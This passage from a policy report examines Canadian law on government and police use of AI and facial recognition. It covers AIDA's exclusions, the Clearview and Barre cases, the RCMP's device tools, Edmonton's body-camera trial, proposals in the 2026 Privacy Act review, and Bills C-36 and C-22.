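If an Edmonton or Toronto officer had run the same search, Clearview would have had the same duties. The municipal force would have had no duties regarding high-impact systems, because it was not engaged in trade. Unlike the RCMP, it could have committed the offence of using unlawfully obtained information, though proving what it knew or believed would have been just as difficult. Provincial privacy law and the Charter would otherwise have applied.

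Deleting the exclusion of government institutions might have changed less than the CCLA hoped. AIDA as tabled placed its operating duties on whoever managed a system's operation, and Clearview ran the database and matching software on its own servers. The RCMP could have argued that its officers only used a service that Clearview managed. To bind the RCMP in a case like this, Parliament would have needed to put duties on people who use a system to make decisions about others.

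### The refugee case and the device tools

The two examples that the CCLA did cite raise different problems. The first was a woman's loss of refugee status in a case involving facial recognition. The Federal Court decided a similar case, *Barre v. Canada*, in 2022. Canada had accepted two women as refugees from Somalia, but the public safety minister later applied to cancel their status, claiming that they were Kenyans who had entered on study permits. The minister relied on comparisons between their photographs and those of two Kenyan students. The women suspected that the border agency had found the matches with Clearview. The minister refused to disclose the method, arguing that the Privacy Act protected details of an investigation. The refugee tribunal accepted this argument and cancelled the women's status. The court found that the tribunal had been wrong to accept the refusal on so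 little justification, and sent the case back for a new decision.

The women never established which software, if any, had produced the match. This supports the CCLA's argument better than the Clearview case does, because the missing information is close to what AIDA would have made operators publish. The women could have learned from a public description of the border agency's face-matching systems whether such a system existed, and they would have had something specific to ask the tribunal about, although the description would not have shown how the agency handled their photographs. The case also shows that existing law can provide a remedy, although only after the women had lost their status and gone to court.

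The CCLA's second example was the RCMP's use of on-device investigative tools, software that officers secretly install on a suspect's phone or computer. The tools can copy messages and photographs and switch on the microphone or camera. The RCMP told the ethics committee in August 2022 that it had used them on 49 devices in 32 investigations since 2017, always with a judge's authorisation. Philippe Dufresne, who had succeeded Therrien as Privacy Commissioner, testified that the RCMP had not told his office about the tools and that he had learned of them from the news.

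This is a serious failure of oversight. As with Clearview, the RCMP started using a powerful tool without telling the regulator, and this time did so for years. But the case is weak evidence about AIDA. The bill defined an AI system as one that uses machine learning or a similar technique to generate content or make decisions, recommendations or predictions. Software that copies a suspect's messages to the police does none of these things. Even if AIDA had applied to the RCMP, it would probably not have covered these tools unless the force had added automated analysis of what they collected.

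The ethics committee had already begun studying facial recognition by then. According to openparliament.ca, one member asked the Privacy Commissioner's office to explain its findings after the RCMP testified that it disagreed with them. In October 2022 the committee recommended a federal moratorium on police and industry use of facial recognition, except after consultation with the Privacy Commissioner or with a judge's authorisation. It reported on the device tools the following month. AIDA was already before Parliament, and the government did not change its exclusions.

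### Facial recognition on Edmonton's body cameras

In December 2025 the Edmonton Police Service began testing facial recognition on officers' body cameras. Up to 50 officers were to wear the cameras, made by the American company Axon, until the end of the month. The software compared the faces they recorded with a watch list of about 7,000 people. The police had flagged most of these people as violent, armed or otherwise high-risk, and several hundred were wanted on serious warrants. Officers received no alerts during the trial. Staff were to review the matches afterwards to see how well the software worked.

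The police compiled the watch list from their own records rather than using one a company had scraped from the internet, so the main dispute in the Clearview case does not apply here. People who happen to meet an officer lose privacy, because the software has to scan their faces to determine that they are not on the list.

Changing the rules for federal institutions would not affect this trial, because the Edmonton police are a municipal force. The federal Privacy Act does not apply to them, and they would have stayed outside AIDA's main duties even if Parliament had deleted the exclusion of government institutions. AIDA could have applied to Axon, which sells across the border, but not to the force's decisions about whom to put on the list or what to do about a match. Those decisions come under Alberta's privacy law for public bodies, which requires an impact assessment for a project like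 this one. Diane McLeod, the province's privacy commissioner, said she received the assessment on 2 December, the day the police announced the trial, and her office was still reviewing it after the cameras were in use.

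## Privacy Act reform and the rules on government AI since the bill lapsed

After Bill C-27 lapsed, the Privacy Act remained the main federal law on what the RCMP and other federal bodies may do with personal information, with or without AI. It came into force in 1983, when most government files were on paper, and Parliament has not significantly updated it since. In April 2026 the federal government began a review that could lead to a new version. The review is relevant to the complaint about AIDA's exclusions because the Privacy Act already covers the RCMP, the border agency and the intelligence agencies, so the debate is now about how strict their rules should be.

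### What the Privacy Act requires now

The Act applies to more than 250 federal institutions. Section 4 allows them to collect only information that relates directly to a program, the rule at issue in the Clearview case. In its consultation paper, *2026 Review of the Privacy Act* (2026), the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat concedes that this rule does not stop institutions from collecting more than they need. Under a federal policy, they should collect only what is "demonstrably necessary", but the policy doesn't have the force of law.

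The Act also does not expressly require institutions to secure the information they hold, report breaches, or assess privacy risks before they start a program. Those requirements exist only in policy. People can ask to see and correct their information, and can go to the Federal Court if an institution refuses access. The Act does not let them go to court over improper collection, use or disclosure. They can complain to the Privacy Commissioner, who can usually only make recommendations.

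The Act also defines personal information as information that is "recorded in any form". A system that scans a face, makes a decision and immediately discards the image may therefore fall outside the Act, even though the scan affected the person. The Secretariat proposes to drop this requirement.

### Information that an institution infers

Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, thinks the Act has a deeper problem because it regulates the point at which an institution collects information, but AI can produce new personal information from data the institution already holds. Cofone (2026), in *Privacy Act Reform for the Age of AI*, gives the example of an institution that feeds people's properly collected addresses, employment status and past dealings with government into a predictive model, which estimates each person's health risk, financial reliability or political leanings. On a plain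 reading of section 4, the institution has not "collected" those estimates, so the section does not limit them.

The Secretariat has accepted much of this argument. It proposes to define the "creation" of personal data to include inferring it, and to treat creation as a form of collection. It also proposes a legal test for collection with four parts:

- the program must have legal authority;
- the data must be reasonably required for a clearly defined purpose;
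- the data must be likely to achieve that purpose;
- there must be no less intrusive way to reasonably achieve it.

Together, the two proposals should mean that an institution has to justify an inference as well as the data behind it. Cofone wants the Act to make this explicit. That would be worth doing, because the Secretariat explains its test only in terms of gathering too much data, and an agency could argue that the test doesn't cover inferences.

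Cofone also criticizes the Secretariat's proposal to legally require privacy impact assessments when a program uses personal data to make a decision about someone. He argues that AI can harm a whole population without any identifiable decision. His main example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records and sent incorrect debt notices to hundreds of thousands of people. The example is odd, because a debt notice looks very much like a decision about someone. Police monitoring of social media is a better example, because a force can analyse thousands of people's posts without making a decision about most of them.

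Cofone would require government institutions to assess any AI system that processes personal information at scale or is likely to affect some groups differently from others. They would also have to test whether the system makes more errors for some groups. The testing requirement resembles AIDA's duty to reduce biased output, but it would apply to government.

### A duty to check where the data came from

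Cofone wants Parliament to write a duty to check a supplier's data into the Privacy Act, both as part of every impact assessment and as a rule for designing AI systems. The proposal responds to the Clearview dispute over whether section 4 implies that duty. According to Cofone, the same disagreement arose in 2024 over Project Wide Awake, under which the RCMP used private services to gather information from social media and other online sources. The RCMP again accepted the Commissioner's recommendations but disputed the duty.

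Such a rule would have required the RCMP to find out how Clearview obtained its pictures before buying licences, whatever the company told it.

Cofone's wording would require institutions to verify that suppliers collected data "in compliance with the Act", but the Privacy Act doesn't bind private companies. Clearview, for example, broke the privacy laws that apply to businesses. The duty would have to refer to whichever law governs the supplier.

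None of the Secretariat's 23 proposals includes this duty. As Privacy Commissioner, Daniel Therrien asked for it in 2021, but the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) did not raise it in its response to the review.

One proposal could help a future buyer of scraped photographs. The Secretariat would define "publicly available" data to include what people post in a public forum and what others compile "from various public sources", and such data would need fewer safeguards. A database like Clearview's arguably fits that description. The Secretariat also writes that the category excludes data in which a person would reasonably expect privacy, but it left this limit out of the definition, and the Privacy Commissioner's office asked it to add the limit there. Biometric data used to identify someone would count as sensitive and need the strongest safeguards, so the face vector made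 from a public profile photograph might get much stronger protection than the photograph.

Another proposal might settle the section 4 dispute indirectly. The Secretariat would let individuals and the Commissioner ask the Federal Court for remedies when an institution collects information improperly. A judge could then decide whether the Act already contains the duty. An express rule would be quicker, because a ruling would require a suitable case and probably take several years.

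### What the review proposes for AI and the police

Treasury Board President Shafqat Ali launched the Privacy Act review on 2 April 2026 (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Government of Canada launches review of the Privacy Act*, 2026). The public had until 10 July to comment. The first of the paper's six themes is making it easier for programs to share personal data without asking for consent, so the review is partly about loosening the Act.

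The main AI proposals concern automated decision systems, which the Secretariat defines broadly enough to include software that only assists a human decision-maker. An institution would have to notify people when such a system used their data to make or support a decision that directly affected them. On request, the institution would have to explain how the system contributed and what data it used. People could also ask for a human to review the decision.

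Cofone worries that these rights would apply only to the final decision. A caseworker who almost always accepts a computer's risk score has, in effect, let the computer decide. But the Secretariat's text covers systems that "make or support" decisions and mentions predictions and recommendations, so the gap is smaller than he suggests.

The Secretariat proposes to attach exceptions to particular duties rather than exempt the police or intelligence agencies from the Act as a whole.

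| Proposed change | Exception for police or national security |
|---|---|
| Programs must reuse data from designated official sources | They may collect the data again |
| Institutions must complete impact assessments and publish summaries | The summary may omit information that could harm an investigation or national security |
| Institutions must describe their data holdings in a public registry | They may withhold entries, but must justify this to oversight bodies |
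| People receive notice of automated decisions | Limited exceptions, which the Act would define |
| The Commissioner can require a published plan to correct a violation | The institution may withhold parts, but must justify this to the Commissioner |
| Re-identifying people in de-identified data becomes an offence | Re-identification stays lawful where necessary for investigations or national security |

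This is much better than AIDA's blanket exclusion. The RCMP would be legally required to assess a program that used face matching to make decisions about people, and to send the assessment to the Commissioner, even if the public saw only part of it. The right to an explanation is less secure, because it depends on a person knowing that an institution used an automated system. If the police could lawfully withhold notice, the person would have no reason to ask. Even someone who suspected that one was used might get no answer, as happened to the women in the *Barre* refugee case.

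### How two civil liberties groups and the Commissioner responded

The BC Civil Liberties Association (BCCLA), which is separate from the CCLA, made the most specific demands on policing. Its *Feedback on the 2026 Review of the Privacy Act* (2026) mainly addresses secondary use, where an institution collects information for one purpose and later uses it for another. The association wants Parliament to prohibit secondary use for policing, immigration enforcement, national security, intelligence and other punitive purposes. Exceptions would require "clear and specific legislation" and independent review with enforceable results. The association also insists that Parliament set these exceptions in statute rather than leave them to cabinet regulations.

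Elsewhere in the same response, the BCCLA calls for banning enforcement-related secondary use "altogether". The version with exceptions is more workable, because a total ban could stop a passport office from giving police the file on a forged application.

The BCCLA also suggests that the government would exempt enforcement from the conditions on sharing, but the Secretariat's text indicates that sharing for investigations would have to meet the same conditions as other sharing. The association's criticism of the conditions themselves is stronger. Sharing would have to serve "a public interest" or directly benefit individuals, and nearly any police request could meet the first of these.

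Its other demands deal with how police acquire and use surveillance tools:

- an impact assessment before any new policing, border or intelligence tool goes into use, whether or not the tool makes decisions about people;
- new assessments for tools already in use;
- a public registry of surveillance tools that vendors help to run;
- approval from an independent oversight body before an agency withholds part of an assessment;
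- a bar on using personal information from private companies unless the institution can document its source, how the company collected it and the legal authority for using it.

The last demand is similar to Cofone's duty to check suppliers, but is broader because it also covers information from private security firms. The BCCLA cites reports that an RCMP officer's affidavit relied on an incident report by a pipeline company's security contractor.

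The BC Freedom of Information and Privacy Association's (FIPA) *Review of the Privacy Act* (2026) recommends general rules that would also affect police and intelligence agencies. Institutions would have to show that using an AI system was necessary and that its benefits justified the loss of privacy. They would have to publish their data-sharing agreements, which the Privacy Commissioner could veto. Predictions about people, such as whether someone will reoffend, would count as sensitive data. FIPA made no separate demand on secondary use for policing or intelligence.

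FIPA also wants people to be able to withdraw their information from AI processing before it begins, partly because a human who reviews a computer's decision afterwards may defer to it. This makes sense for a benefits application but would not work for a police investigation, because a suspect could opt out of the search. FIPA discusses an exception only for circumstances such as emergencies.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada supported most of the review but objected to the proposal on its own powers. Under the proposal, the Commissioner could order an institution to write and publish a corrective action plan, and could go to court if the institution did not carry it out. But the institution would choose what went into the plan, and the office warned that this could replace "one non-binding mechanism with another". The RCMP's response to the Clearview findings supports the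 objection, because the force could respond in much the same way under the proposal. The office wants the power to order compliance as a last resort.

### The Directive on Automated Decision-Making

In 2023, the innovation department defended AIDA's scope by pointing to Treasury Board rules on how federal bodies use AI. The main one is the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which applies to departments that automate all or part of an administrative decision with a system they developed or bought after April 2020. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says that other government uses of AI fall outside the directive, although general rules on privacy and security still apply.

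The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as in force in April 2024, required a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before putting a system into production, and to publish the results. The assessment determined which further safeguards the department had to apply. The department also had to update the assessment on a schedule and notify people before a decision. Earlier amendments had extended the Directive to internal services such as hiring and the security screening of employees. That weakens one criticism of AIDA, because the Directive could cover the defence department's use of AI in hiring if the software helped to make decisions and was new enough.

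The 2021 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's Directive exempted national security systems. Officials began another review in 2024 and planned to publish the results in late spring 2025, so some details may have changed.

The Directive already regulated some government AI when Konikoff and others criticized AIDA, but it does little about the uses that worried them most. It covers administrative decisions, which clearly include granting a visa or a benefit. It is much less clear that a detective makes an administrative decision by running a photograph through a face-search tool and following up a match.

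The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat acknowledged other limits in its 2026 paper. It wrote that the Directive "is not law" and that it covers about 100 departments out of the more than 250 institutions under the Privacy Act. It added that no federal legislation fills the gap in protection against the risks of AI and automated decisions. AIDA's critics had made a similar argument in 2023.

### The bills before Parliament in 2026

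The government is again legislating for business first. On 15 June 2026 Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, introduced Bill C-36, which would replace the federal privacy rules for companies. The Government of Canada (2026) presented it as a key part of its national AI strategy. The law firm Gowling WLG (2026) notes that the bill has provisions on automated decisions but no separate AI statute, so it would not replace AIDA.

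Under Bill C-36, a new commission could issue binding orders to companies and impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue. The most serious offences would carry fines of up to $25 million or 5%, according to the law firm Hicks Morley (2026). The Privacy Commissioner would still have no comparable power over the RCMP. Cofone warned of this imbalance in May, arguing that the Privacy Act, which the Supreme Court has called quasi-constitutional, "cannot be less protective than commercial legislation". As a legal claim this goes too far, because that status affects how courts interpret the Act but does not oblige Parliament to strengthen it. Even so, giving people weaker remedies against the police than against companies is hard to justify.

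Bill C-36 would have a limited effect on public bodies. FIPA complained that the bill's consequential amendments would change oversight and resources under the Privacy Act while the public was still commenting on the review. As of 19 September, the bill was waiting for Parliament's fall session (Rijo, 2026, *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*).

The Privacy Act proposals were further behind, and in August were still policy options rather than a bill. The Secretariat plans to publish a report at the end of its review. Bill C-22, which would expand police powers, moved much faster. It would let police compel a company to identify a subscriber on "reasonable grounds to suspect". The House of Commons passed it on 18 June. The bill went through committee study, report stage and third reading in one day, according to Parliament Audit's *In a Single Day, the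 Lawful Access Bill Cleared Committee* (2026), and then went to the Senate.

The demands for Privacy Act reform described here come from Cofone, the two British Columbia groups and the Commissioner, not from Konikoff or the CCLA, whose 2023 recommendations were about Bill C-27. A stronger Privacy Act could provide part of the "shared or cognate" framework that the CCLA wanted for government institutions. It would not achieve the CCLA's Recommendation 20, to regulate companies that build AI for defence and intelligence agencies, because the Privacy Act places duties on the agencies, not their suppliers.
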